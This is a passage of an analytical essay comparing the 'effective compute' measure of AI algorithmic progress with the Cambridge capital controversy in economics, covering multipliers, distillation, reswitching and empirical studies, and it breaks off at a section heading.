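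The assumption that one number can describe a model's capability is more troublesome, and Ho and colleagues concede that it is false. Their fit explains about 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the two companies aim at different skills. If so, which company has the better software depends on what a user wants it for.

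### Weights without prices

Economists usually can't observe a production function directly, so they infer each input's contribution from prices. AI researchers can instead train a model with each method and compare the results. Like a Malmquist index, the CEG multiplier holds output fixed and needs no prices.

This is an advantage because researchers can compare methods that nobody sells, and they don't have to worry about discounts, monopoly profits or badly informed buyers. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, make a similar argument for hardware. They measure the stock of computers in operations per second, and consider this more defensible than the usual practice of adding different kinds of capital by their money value.

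But counting operations leaves out other resources, such as time, energy and money. FlashAttention, a faster way of carrying out one step in a transformer, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations, so it has no effect on the CEG multiplier. The multiplier can also overstate the benefit of better training data, because it leaves out what the data cost. If a dataset halves the compute needed for training, its multiplier is 2, whether the developer downloaded it for free or paid experts a billion dollars to write it. With prices, we could compare the cost of the data with the cost of the compute it saves.

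*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* includes an example that shows how much the unit matters. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The post suggests a rough breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

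If the gain is measured in operations, only the algorithms and the data count, so it is about 40×. The breakdown is a plausibility check, not a measurement, but it shows that the savings in dollars and in operations can differ by a factor of 15.

Better use of hardware is also easy to count twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their maximum speed. The company buys more chips, which are harder to coordinate, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. They could reasonably claim a 1.5-fold improvement in software. But an outside analyst who estimates training compute from the number of chips, assuming they run at 60%, has already included that improvement and would count it again by multiplying that estimate by 1.5.

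Without prices, researchers also have no obvious way to average over different tasks. If customers pay more for coding than for identifying places in photographs, an economist can give coding more weight. Effective compute gives a separate exchange rate for each task, and the researcher has to choose how to combine them. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index of AI progress from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset, much as financial firms build stock-market indexes, and gave more weight to benchmarks with more contributions. Those weights reflect what researchers focus on, which may not be what is most useful.

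Scher's headline result of 60× a year depends on weights that he chose himself. He gave the lower and middle capability levels similar weights and the highest levels none. We can recalculate the result from his published trends with other weights, averaging the logarithms of the yearly gains:

| Weights on the capability levels | Compute saving per year |
|---|---|
| Scher's weights | 57× |
| Scher's weights, without the trend at 45 points | 25× |
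| Equal weights | 30× |
| Median level | 16× |

Removing one trend out of nine more than halves the result. Scher also reports the median and calls both figures reasonable readings of the data. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that some of the trends start from models whose developers made up for inefficient software with a lot of compute. When Scher reran the analysis without two of the suspected models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, the weighted result fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

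### Building a model and running it

Training improvements reduce the operations needed to build a better model, while inference improvements reduce the operations needed to run a given model. Since both save operations, we can add the savings without using prices, but we need to know how much people will use the model.

In an invented example, methods A and B produce equally good models. Method A needs 10²⁵ FLOP for training and 4 × 10¹³ FLOP to answer each query. Method B needs 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training but only 10¹³ FLOP per query. With n queries, the totals are

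A: 10²⁵ + 4 × 10¹³ · n

B: 3 × 10²⁵ + 10¹³ · n

They are equal when 3 × 10¹³ · n = 2 × 10²⁵, or at about 6.7 × 10¹¹ queries. That is 1.8 billion queries a day for a year.

| Queries answered | Total compute, A (FLOP) | Total compute, B (FLOP) | Method that needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | A, by a factor of 2.2 |
| 6.7 × 10¹¹ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | Equal |
| 10¹³ | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | B, by a factor of 3.2 |

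An estimate based on training compute alone would rate A three times better than B, however many people used the models. Each model's total compute rises linearly with the number of queries, and two different straight lines cross at most once, so once B needs less compute than A, it also needs less at any higher number of queries.

Developers make this trade-off deliberately by training a smaller network on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which wastes training compute but makes the model cheaper to run. Patel and Han write that leading models are up to 100 times "overtrained" by that rule. If software is judged by training compute alone, this sensible decision makes it look worse.

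Reasoning models shift compute in the other direction: they reach a given score with less training but use much more compute for each answer. A commenter on Scher's post pointed out that training compute used to be a good proxy for the cost of getting a given benefit from AI, and that reasoning models have weakened this connection.

Some forecasters convert training gains into inference gains. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a Forethought paper about what might happen if AI systems took over AI research, estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of two to four. The lower figure comes from improvements that get the same performance from a smaller network. If the network is half the size, the Chinchilla rule implies that it needs half as much training text, so training compute falls to a quarter,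 while the compute for each query falls by half. The upper figure comes from other improvements, which help training and inference about equally.

The same paper then changes the unit again, measuring software by how many AI researchers a company could run in parallel. Software counts as doubling when an improvement is as useful as having twice as many copies. The paper estimates that training efficiency doubles every 6 months, but it treats the greater ability from better training as more valuable than extra copies, so it shortens the doubling time to 3 months. Growth of 4× a year in training efficiency becomes 16× a year in the new unit. The conversion depends on a judgement about how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth, which can't be settled by a training experiment.

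### Performance the old method can't reach

All these comparisons assume that the old method could match the new one with enough compute. Suppose an old method has a loss floor of 2.0, and every hundredfold increase in compute halves its distance from that floor. Going from a loss of 2.2 to 2.1 takes 100 times more compute, and reaching 2.05 takes another factor of 100. No amount of compute gets it to 1.95. If a new method reaches 1.95, its CEG multiplier is undefined, as Gundlach and colleagues note in their formal definition, although people may informally call it infinite.

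Some new abilities have no position on the old curve. A model that accepts only text won't recognise a photograph, however long its developer trains it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists images, tools and training on human feedback among the changes that can't really be measured as efficiency gains. It also discusses methods for handling much longer documents, which seem very important but which its author can't quantify.

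Economists face the same difficulty with new products. Hicks proposed to handle it with reservation prices, the prices at which sales would fall to zero, and economists can usually find such a price by extending a demand curve. The nearest equivalent for software is to extend the old method's scaling curve to a performance that nobody has reached with it. But the scaling curve may flatten out before it reaches that performance, and small-scale experiments may not show where.

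This is one reason MIRI distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Analysts can measure it from existing models, much as a statistical office can compare the prices of products on sale in both years. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better software. To express it as an amount of compute used with the old method, we have to imagine what that method would have done with far more compute than anyone gave it. Measures of catch-up progress therefore leave out the newest abilities, as the matched-model method leaves out new products.

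A disagreement about the Forethought paper shows how confusing this can become. According to the paper, 30 years of AI progress in one year would require either enormous efficiency gains or a new paradigm that brings huge progress "without significant increases in effective compute". In an online discussion, a reader asked how the second route was possible. If effective compute is the amount of compute the old method would need for the same performance, then more capability means more effective compute by definition. The reader suggested that the paper might have meant the old paradigm would need an infinite amount.

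The reply was that the answer depends on the paradigm used for measuring. Suppose that in a new paradigm, doubling compute improved capability as much as a thousandfold increase does today. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so each doubling in the new paradigm would be worth about ten in the old one. Progress that multiplied effective compute by 100 in the new units would therefore multiply it by about 10²⁰ in the old ones.

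This answers the reader's question, but it makes the paper's sentence true only when the new paradigm is the reference. It is an extreme version of the difference between LSTMs and transformers, where doubling a transformer's compute is equivalent to about 1.4 doublings of an LSTM's. The reader's suggestion of an infinite amount describes a separate case, where the old paradigm never catches up and no conversion exists.

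### Distillation

Effective compute treats performance as the result of a training method and an amount of compute. Distillation adds another input, a large model called the teacher. Two developers with the same code, texts and compute will get different results if only one of them has a strong teacher. If we count the teacher as part of the software, our measure of software includes the large amount of compute used earlier to train the teacher. If we instead count that training as compute, we have to decide how much of it to assign to each student model.

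Suppose a teacher takes 100 units of compute to train, and a student that performs equally well takes 3. These are roughly the proportions of BERT and DistilBERT, although DistilBERT performed slightly worse than its teacher. If we count only the student's own compute, the CEG multiplier is 100/3, or about 33. If we also count all of the teacher's compute, the multiplier is 100/103, or slightly less than 1. If we divide the teacher's compute equally among ten students, each student's total is 13 units and the multiplier is about 7.7.

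| Compute charged to the student | CEG multiplier |
|---|---|
| Its own training only | 33× |
| Its own training and a tenth of the teacher's | 7.7× |
| Its own training and all of the teacher's | 0.97× |

The right answer depends on the purpose of the estimate. A company that already owns the teacher, or would have trained it anyway, needs 3 extra units of compute to train a student. If the question is how much compute the world needs to reach the student's performance for the first time, the answer is 103 units. Accountants have a similar problem when one process yields several products, and they divide the shared cost by convention.

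Counting only the compute used in the main training run used to be a smaller mistake. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Since then, developers have relied much more on distillation, text written by other models and reasoning training, all of which can use a lot of compute outside the model's own pre-training run.

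Distillation also makes catch-up progress depend on the compute used to train frontier models. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, distillation is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of a given quality has fallen by about 3× a year. As the largest models improve, so do the small ones trained on their outputs, even if the distillation method stays the same. If an estimate of software progress leaves out the compute used to train the large models, these gains look like better software. Multiplying that estimate by the growth in leading companies' training compute then double-counts the compute that improved the large models.

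## The Cambridge controversy over measuring capital

Index-number formulas use prices to combine unlike quantities. The prices of machines and other capital goods depend partly on the interest rate, which is a problem for any theory that explains the interest rate by the quantity of capital. From the mid-1950s to the mid-1970s, economists at the University of Cambridge, led by Joan Robinson and Piero Sraffa, argued over this with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow of MIT, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The English side proved its central point, as Samuelson admitted in 1966, but most economists went on using a single quantity of capital.

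### Robinson's question

In her 1953–54 article "The Production Function and the Theory of Capital", Robinson called the production function "a powerful instrument of miseducation". Students learn to write Q = f(L, K), where Q is output, L is labour and K is capital. Their teachers explain that labour is measured in hours and that measuring output involves an index-number problem, but move on before anyone asks what units K is measured in.

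Capital is easy to measure if the economy produces only one good. Suppose that good is corn, which people can either eat or plant. Capital is then seed, measured in bushels. If planting 100 more bushels brings in 105 more at the harvest, the return on capital is 5%, and we don't need any prices to calculate it.

Cohen and Harcourt (2003), in *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?*, list three conclusions that follow from this one-good model under the usual assumptions, such as competition and diminishing returns. Samuelson called them parables:

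1. The interest rate equals the marginal product of capital, which depends on technology.
2. An economy with more capital per worker has a lower interest rate, a higher ratio of capital to output and higher sustainable consumption.
3. The division of income between workers and owners of capital depends on how scarce labour and capital are, and on how much each adds to output.

The third conclusion was politically important. The American economist John Bates Clark had written in 1891 that, under natural law, a social class gets what it contributes to output. Robinson thought instead that owners of capital receive income because the law gives them property and, with it, the power to claim part of what others produce.

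### Why the measure is circular

The argument against a single quantity of capital, K, starts from the fact that different capital goods, such as looms and lorries, share no physical unit, so we can add them up only by value. Their value depends on the interest rate, whether we calculate it from the cost of making them, which includes interest on money spent earlier, or from the income they will bring in. A machine that earns 100 a year for 20 years is worth about 1,246 at an interest rate of 5% and 851 at 10%. But the theory was supposed to explain the interest rate by the quantity of capital, and we can't measure that quantity without already knowing the interest rate.

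The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had already described the problem early in the century, and Sraffa had explained it to Robinson in a letter in 1936. *MIT and the Other Cambridge* (Backhouse, 2014) quotes letters from 1953 in which Solow complained that he couldn't understand a word of Robinson's paper. Harry Johnson, a Cambridge economist, replied that everyone knew measured capital depended on the interest rate, and that Robinson had contributed a convenient way to analyse this dependence using a few distinct production techniques.

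A circular theory can still be consistent, since we can often solve for two unknowns together. Irving Fisher argued in 1907 that a set of simultaneous equations determines the interest rate. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk objected that such equations don't identify a cause. The later dispute was more about whether more capital always goes with a lower interest rate in the solution, as it does in the corn economy.

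A change in the interest rate affects the value of capital in two ways. It can change the value of the same physical goods, which is called a price Wicksell effect. It can also lead producers to switch to a technique that uses different goods, which is called a real Wicksell effect.

### Samuelson's champagne

Samuelson (1966), in *A Summing Up*, compared two imaginary ways of making champagne from labour, time and free grapes. In technique a, 7 units of labour make brandy in one period, which turns into one unit of champagne in the next. In technique b, 2 units of labour make grape juice in the first period, and the juice ripens into wine in the second. Shaking the wine in the third period takes another 6 units of labour and produces one unit of champagne.

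Producers pay wages at the start of each period and bear interest at rate r until the champagne is ready. If the wage for a unit of labour is 1, the costs are

a: 7(1 + r)²

b: 2(1 + r)³ + 6(1 + r)

Setting these equal and dividing by (1 + r) gives

2(1 + r)² − 7(1 + r) + 6 = 0

so the techniques cost the same when 1 + r is 1.5 or 2, which means interest rates of 50% and 100%. At an interest rate of zero, only the total amount of labour matters, and a is cheaper by 7 to 8. At 75%, b is cheaper by 21.2 to 21.4, because most of its labour comes late and bears interest for only one period. At 150%, three periods of compound interest on the first 2 units of labour have become so expensive that a is cheaper again, by 43.8 to 46.3.

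This is reswitching. One technique is best at low and high interest rates, and another is best in between. We can't call either technique more capital-intensive in general, since a fall in the interest rate makes producers adopt b in one case and abandon it in the other. (The interest rates look absurd, but if each period lasts ten years, they are about 4% and 7% a year.)

To find the demand for capital, consider an economy that finishes one unit of champagne every period and always has goods at every stage of production. With technique a, just after producers pay wages, they have invested 7 in the newest batch and 7(1 + r) in the brandy from the period before. Dividing by the 7 units of labour in use gives the capital per unit of labour, and the same method works for b:

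a: 2 + r

b: [8 + 2(1 + r) + 2(1 + r)²] / 8

These values are in units of the wage. Dividing them by the cost of a unit of champagne converts them to champagne, as the following table shows.

| Interest rate | Cheaper technique | Capital per 100 units of labour | Output per 100 units of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | a | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| 25% | a | 20.6 | 14.3 |
| Just below 50% | a | 15.9 | 14.3 |
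| Just above 50% | b | 12.3 | 12.5 |
| 75% | b | 10.4 | 12.5 |
| Just below 100% | b | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| Just above 100% | a | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| 150% | a | 8.0 | 14.3 |

In the corn economy, the demand for capital would fall from each row of the table to the next. Here it jumps from 8.9 to 10.7 as the interest rate rises past 100%. Economists call this capital-reversing, or reverse capital deepening. An economy with 10 units of capital per 100 units of labour could be in equilibrium at an interest rate of about 81%, using b, or about 111%, using a, so we can't infer the interest rate from the quantity of capital. Output doesn't follow the parable either, because an economy with an interest rate just below 100% produces and consumes less per worker than one with a rate just above it.

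The jumps at 50% and 100% are real Wicksell effects, and the gradual changes at other rates are price Wicksell effects. The direction of the price effects depends on the unit of value. As the interest rate rises from 0% to 50%, the capital in technique a falls from 28.6 to 15.9 measured in champagne, but rises from 200 to 250 measured in wages. At 100%, capital jumps by a fifth in either unit, because prices are the same for both techniques at that rate.

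### Attempts to rescue a single quantity of capital

In his first reply, in 1955, Solow agreed that a consistent measure of capital exists only in very special cases, and doubted that economists needed one. He and Samuelson had studied under Leontief, who had proved how strict the conditions for an aggregate are. They were already working on models with many separate goods, and according to Backhouse, they did not recognise themselves in Robinson's description of mainstream economics.

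Solow's growth models of 1956 and 1957 nevertheless used one kind of capital. He defended this on empirical grounds, arguing that if the data look as if a simple economy had produced them, the model can give rough estimates of how much growth comes from capital and how much from technical progress. He never claimed to have derived the model from an economy with many kinds of machines. Whether a close statistical fit is enough to support this defence became a separate dispute.

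In 1956, the Australian economist Trevor Swan imagined capital as a Meccano set, a construction toy whose pieces the owners could rebuild into any machine instantly and at no cost. They would then always have the right machines for current wages and interest rates. But this assumes that capital is a single good, so it avoids Robinson's question.

In a comment on Robinson's article, David Champernowne proposed a chain index instead. It compares two techniques only at an interest rate where both are equally cheap, so that they share the same prices, and multiplies these comparisons together. This removes price Wicksell effects, but it doesn't work if there is reswitching. In the champagne example, b uses 0.775 times as much capital as a at an interest rate of 50%, and a uses 1.2 times as much as b at 100%. If the index for a starts at 1, it is 0.775 for b and then 0.93 for a when a returns.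 The same technique is therefore assigned two different quantities of capital, just as chained price indexes can drift even when every price returns to its starting value.

Samuelson tried in 1962 to show that a one-good model could stand in for a more realistic economy. He called this stand-in the surrogate production function. For each technique, let y be net output per worker, k the value of capital per worker and w the wage. Whatever doesn't go to workers goes to owners of capital, so

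w = y − rk

If k is constant, the graph of w against r is a straight line with slope −k, so we can read the quantity of capital from the slope. The economy also can't switch between two techniques twice, because two different straight lines cross at most once. But to get straight lines, Samuelson had to assume that every industry uses capital and labour in the same proportions. Relative prices then don't change with the interest rate, and the many goods behave like one good. In the champagne economy, the graphs are curves that cross twice.

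David Levhari, an MIT student, made a last attempt in 1965 to rule out reswitching in economies where every product contributes, directly or indirectly, to making every other. Several economists produced counterexamples, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published a symposium on the question in 1966. In his contribution, which includes the champagne example, Samuelson conceded that, contrary to the old parables, lower interest rates can go along with less capital per unit of output and less consumption.

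Solow had meanwhile tried to do without a quantity of capital. In 1963 he asked how much extra consumption a society could have later if it consumed a little less now. If giving up 100 units this year allows 110 more next year, the rate of return is 10%, and calculating it doesn't require adding up machines. Luigi Pasinetti of Cambridge objected that this explains the interest rate in the traditional way only if we implicitly assume that capital-reversing never happens. Solow disputed this.

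### The retreat to general equilibrium

After 1966, Frank Hahn and Christopher Bliss defended mainstream theory with general equilibrium models, which treat every good at every date as a separate commodity and solve for all the prices together. Each type of machine earns its own marginal product, and the models contain no total for capital, so Robinson's question about its units no longer applies.

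This defence keeps the principle that prices depend on preferences, resources and technology, but gives up the parables. Bliss concluded in 1975 that general equilibrium theory gives no reason to expect an input to be cheaper in an economy that has more of it. Hahn accepted that the theory doesn't require incomes to be explained by relative scarcity, and was as harsh about aggregate production functions as the critics were. So by then the leading theorists on both sides agreed on most of the mathematics.

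### Comparing economies and describing change

Robinson came to think that reswitching wasn't the main problem, and in 1975 she published the article "The Unimportance of Reswitching". She objected more strongly to treating differences between economies in equilibrium as changes over time. She compared this to putting still photographs through a projector and expecting to see a film of capital accumulating.

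The champagne table illustrates this objection. Each row describes an economy that has had the same interest rate for a long time and has the right goods in its cellars. Suppose the rate in one such economy falls from 110% to 90%. According to the table, it should now use technique b, but its producers own brandy and would need three periods to finish their first champagne made by the new method. The table doesn't show what happens in the meantime, when they might consume less, lose money on existing stocks, or change their expectations of future prices. Robinson thought such events could also change where the economy ended up, so that no equilibrium exists independently of the path towards it.

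Samuelson and Solow agreed that economists needed to study what happens outside equilibrium, but thought that they were doing this and their critics weren't. Robinson's theory of capital compared steady states, and Sraffa's model left out time. Solow's growth model was simplified, but it specified how an economy moves when it isn't growing steadily.

The turn to general equilibrium theory made the problem harder for everyone. In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that the theory gives no general reason to expect an economy to move towards equilibrium after a disturbance. Cohen and Harcourt regard this as support for Robinson, though they admit that the English side never developed a widely used alternative to equilibrium analysis.

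### How often it happens

For decades nobody could point to a real example of reswitching, and the historian of economics Mark Blaug was still raising this as an objection in 2001. Earlier researchers had looked for examples in input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. But they compared the full set of methods from one country or year with the full set from another, even though a producer who knows both sets can mix them, for example by using old methods in farming and new ones in steelmaking.

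Han and Schefold (2005), in *An Empirical Investigation of Paradoxes*, allowed such mixtures. They compared 32 tables from nine industrialised countries, covering 1968 to 1990, in all 496 possible pairs, and let each industry use the method from either table in a pair. With 33 industries, each pair gives more than eight billion combinations, so they used linear programming to find the cheapest at each rate of profit, which in their model equals the rate of interest.

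They examined 4,389 switches of technique. Capital per worker rose with the rate of profit in 60 of them, or 1.4%. Their headline figure of 3.65% also includes cases in which the unexpected change occurred only in the method of the industry that switched. They found one case of reswitching, between the West German and Canadian methods of making rubber and plastics in 1990. The cheapest combination used the Canadian method at rates of profit up to 64%, the West German method from 65% to 69%, and the Canadian method again at 70%.

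Those rates are implausibly high because the tables leave out long-lived machines and buildings. Han and Schefold also had to treat amounts of money as if they were physical quantities. The exact frequency therefore means little, but it suggests that capital-reversing is unusual. It is less unusual if we count pairs of tables instead of switches, because the average pair had about nine switches. As many as 60 of the 496 pairs, or 12%, could have had at least one reversal.

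Zambelli (2017), in *The Aggregate Production Function is NOT Neoclassical*, seems to have found the opposite. He used data for 30 countries and 31 industries from 1995 to 2011, and let each industry use any method found in any of the countries and years. He then tested whether the value of capital per worker, for a given output, fell as the rate of profit rose. When farm products were the economy's only net output and capital was also measured in farm products, the value fell at 41% of the points he examined. The figure was 15% for retail trade and 100% for food manufacturing. The value fell over the whole range of profit rates for only four of the 31 industries.

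The results are less dramatic for a bundle of all the industries' products, which is closer to how statisticians measure a national economy. With a fixed bundle, capital per worker fell at 97% of the points. When Zambelli fixed the total value of output but let its composition vary, it fell at 79%.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Vienneau (2021) points out in *On The Empirical Verification Of The Cambridge Capital Controversy* that Zambelli includes price Wicksell effects, whereas reverse capital deepening usually means a real effect at a switch of technique. Vienneau sympathises with the English side but thinks that price effects wouldn't trouble a well-informed defender of mainstream theory, because the direction of these effects depends on the unit of value. Kalb (2022) applied the usual definition to Zambelli's data and found reverse capital deepening at fewer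 than 2% of the switches, a result similar to Han and Schefold's.

*The rarity of reswitching explained* (Schefold 2023) reports Kalb's result and offers a mathematical reason for it. Schefold had proved in 1976 that the probability of reswitching is greater than zero, and he expected reswitching to be common. He now shows that, under several alternative assumptions about how prices respond to the rate of profit, the probability approaches zero as the number of industries grows. This is the probability for a given switch, and a large economy has more switches, so it could still contain a reversal somewhere. The result also assumes that possible new methods are evenly spread, which other critics of mainstream theory dispute.

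Schefold doesn't think this rescues the parables, because he has found another problem. With the mathematician Götz Kersting, he estimated that if there are s possible combinations of methods, only about ⅔ ln s of them are the cheapest at some rate of profit. Zambelli's data contain 510 methods for each of 31 industries, or about 10⁸⁴ combinations. The formula predicts about 130 such cheapest combinations, and Zambelli found 100. Kersting and Schefold expect only one or two at realistic rates of profit, and these use almost the same amount of capital per worker. Changes in wages and interest rates would then hardly affect how much capital producers use, so marginal products couldn't explain how income is divided.

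Some of the original critics thought these counts were irrelevant. Sraffa insisted that a theoretical measure, unlike a statistical one, has to be absolutely precise. Robinson wrote that nothing could be "more idle" than arguing about whether reswitching occurs in reality. They were right that one counterexample refutes a claim about all economies. But an economist who uses total capital only for rough estimates needs to know how often the exceptions occur and how large they are, which a counterexample can't show.

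### Keeping the factors separate

Baqaee and Farhi (2018), in *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, accept the English side's criticism and build a theory that doesn't need a single quantity of capital. They start with a network of industries, each with its own production function, and include as many separate inputs as necessary. They still have an aggregate production function, which relates the economy's total output to all of these inputs, but they derive its shape instead of assuming it.

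One of their results concerns the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of capital to labour changes when their relative price changes by 1%. In an economy with just one type of each, there are two sources of substitution. Firms can replace labour with capital, and customers can switch to products that use more capital. Suppose two industries are the same size, and capital receives 20% of income in one and 60% in the other. If firms in both industries have an elasticity of θ, and customers have an elasticity of ε between the two products, the elasticity for the whole economy is

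σ = ⅚ θ + ⅙ ε

The weight on ε is the variance of capital's share across the industries, 0.04, divided by 0.4 × 0.6, where 0.4 is capital's share in the whole economy. Even if no firm can replace labour with capital (θ = 0), the economy can, because customers can change what they buy.

Baqaee and Farhi also reproduce Samuelson's champagne example. They treat labour in each period as a separate input, and brandy and wine as intermediate goods. A one-good model fitted to this economy's output, wages and value of capital at one interest rate gives wrong answers at other rates. The problem remains if they replace the sudden switch between techniques with gradual substitution. Exact reswitching disappears, but capital per worker still rises with the interest rate over part of the range.

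Some economists think capital is no harder to aggregate than labour. They argue that adding up skilled and unskilled workers by hours is just as hard to justify, and that Robinson's contemporaries worried less about it mainly because labour seemed to have a natural unit. Cohen and Harcourt see a difference because competition tends to equalise the rate of return on all kinds of capital, but not the wages of surgeons and cleaners. A single interest rate therefore affects the value of every machine.

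Baqaee and Farhi assume competitive markets without distortions such as taxes or monopoly, and customers who buy goods in the same proportions whatever their income. Their formulas describe responses to small changes, and applying them requires data on every industry and on how easily it can substitute one input for another. Economists in the 1960s had neither the data nor the computers to do this.

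### Who won

Cohen and Harcourt consider the results about as decisive as they could have been. The parables hold in a one-good economy, but every attempt to extend them to many goods failed, and Samuelson acknowledged this in print. Cohen and Harcourt aren't neutral, since Harcourt belonged to the English side and wrote the best-known history of the dispute from its point of view. But Backhouse, who tells the story from MIT's side, also reports that Samuelson conceded the theoretical question.

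MIT's economists didn't think they had lost much, because they had always regarded the one-good model as a rough tool and saw no reason to abandon it when it was proved inexact. Blaug complained that the English side treated a car that needed five tyres instead of four as a reason to give up cars and use aeroplanes. Joseph Stiglitz, who had studied at MIT, reviewed Harcourt's book in *The Cambridge-Cambridge Controversy in the Theory of Capital* (1974). He described himself as a partisan and set out three major issues on which he thought the English theorists were mistaken.

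On the English side, Nicholas Kaldor proposed another explanation of profits in 1955, which Pasinetti developed. In its simplest form, workers spend all their wages and capitalists save a fraction s of their profits. Investment must equal saving, so dividing both by the value of capital gives g = s · r, where g is the growth rate of capital and r is the rate of profit. If capital grows by 3% a year and capitalists save half their profits, the rate of profit is 6%. The calculation doesn't use the marginal product of capital. Samuelson and his MIT colleague Franco Modigliani replied in 1966 that this explanation could be part of a larger theory that also included marginal products.

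Few economists adopted Kaldor's theory. In the 1970s, high inflation and unemployment drew attention away from capital theory, which offered little help with either. Productivity growth also slowed sharply, and economists trying to explain the slowdown used Solow's method of measuring productivity because it was practical. Models with a single quantity of capital became standard again in the 1980s. Baqaee and Farhi conclude that the English side won the theoretical argument but arguably failed to change which models economists use, partly because economists give up a model only when they have another to replace it.

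## Which parts of the capital critique apply to effective compute

Some of the objections that Robinson and her allies made to a single quantity of capital fit effective compute much better than others. The charge of circularity fits best, because the definition of effective compute already contains the performance that people use it to explain. Robinson's complaint about treating comparisons as if they described change over time also fits well. The objection about units fits software but not compute. Reswitching could happen, but researchers haven't found a convincing case, and the dispute over interest and profits has no counterpart in effective compute. The economists and AI researchers who supply the evidence didn't draw these parallels.

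### Units

Robinson asked in what units capital, K, is measured. Nobody had as good an answer for a stock of looms and lorries as we have for training compute and effective compute. Training compute is measured in operations, so we can compare a 2012 training run with a 2026 one without knowing any prices. Effective compute is measured in operations used in the way the reference method uses them.

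The software multiplier is a ratio between two amounts of compute, so it has no unit of its own. A network design, a dataset and a learning-rate schedule have nothing physical in common that we could count. We can therefore compare one set of software choices with another at some level of performance, but we can't say how much software a company has.

Even operations are not entirely uniform. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied the training that teaches models to reason by rewarding correct answers. Switching the calculations in a model's final layer to 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits, raised the estimated ceiling on the share of maths problems it could solve from 52% to 61%. A simple count of operations treats high- and low-precision arithmetic alike. This problem is minor compared with adding up capital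 goods as different as looms and lorries.

### True by definition

Sraffa asked in 1962 what use a quantity of capital is if it depends on the interest rate and so can't help to determine it, as Cohen and Harcourt recount. To calculate effective compute, we likewise need to know the model's performance first. Let R(C) be the performance that the reference algorithm reaches with compute C, and let P be the performance of a new model. The new model's effective compute E is the number that satisfies

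R(E) = P

The claim that more effective compute gives more capability then only restates that R rises with compute. It would hold even if the developer had trained the model on the test answers, because the model would score higher and so have higher effective compute.

This circularity is in one respect worse than the one in capital theory. Economists could often solve for the interest rate and the value of capital together, using other equations about technology and saving. The definition of effective compute includes no such equations. It converts a score into an amount of compute, and converting that amount back returns the same score.

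Effective compute explains something only when a multiplier measured in one setting predicts the result in another. Suppose researchers find that a new method with 10¹⁸ FLOP matches the reference method with three times as much. Before training anything larger, they could write down the prediction that the new method with 10²⁰ FLOP will match the reference method with 3 × 10²⁰. They would then train both with equal tuning and repeat the runs to measure the noise. A constant multiplier should predict the results better than assuming either that the new method brings no gain at the larger scale or that the gain keeps changing at the rate seen in the small runs.

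The scaling curves of Gundlach and colleagues allow a rough version of this test. The transformer's multiplier over the LSTM doubles between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a constant multiplier fails after one tenfold increase in compute. For the four later changes to the transformer, a constant multiplier would be wrong by only about 10% over the same range.

Khatri and colleagues ran a more demanding test on reasoning training. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a long run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. They also extended runs that used other companies' recipes. The stable recipes stayed near their predicted curves, so the predicted gaps between them were about right too. However, they predicted whole curves and didn't assume a constant multiplier.

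### From one task to another

An effective-compute multiplier could also predict performance on tasks not used to measure it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, assume that models trained on the same text to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their designs differ. They checked this for two versions of the transformer, one that normalises signals before each layer's main computation and one that does so afterwards. On several easy tests, including one of school science questions, both versions followed the same relation between loss and accuracy. If this holds generally, a compute saving measured by loss is also a saving on other tasks.

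Models with different designs can have the same loss but perform differently on other tasks. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained about 100 models with ten different designs on the same web text, then trained them further on language tests. Three of the models had the same pre-training loss, 1.61, so they have the same effective compute if we measure it by loss. But their scores differed on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. A plain transformer scored 78.3. A Funnel Transformer, which compresses the text as it passes through the network, scored 68.0. An MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention in part of the network with a simpler operation, scored 58.9.

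Both results may be right, since Lourie and colleagues compared two similar versions and Tay and colleagues compared designs that were less alike. The extra training on the tests could also have favoured some designs. The safest conclusion is that a multiplier measured by loss carries over to other tasks when the methods are similar and the training text is the same.

Lourie and colleagues warn that changing the text breaks the link between loss and capabilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which researchers trained models on text from which they had removed a chosen subject. They calculated what fraction of each filtered model's compute an ordinary model would need to match its loss on that subject. This multiplier kept falling as the runs grew, because the filtered models improved more slowly with compute. It would be a poor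 guide to the same models' ability in any other subject.

### Two methods that change places twice

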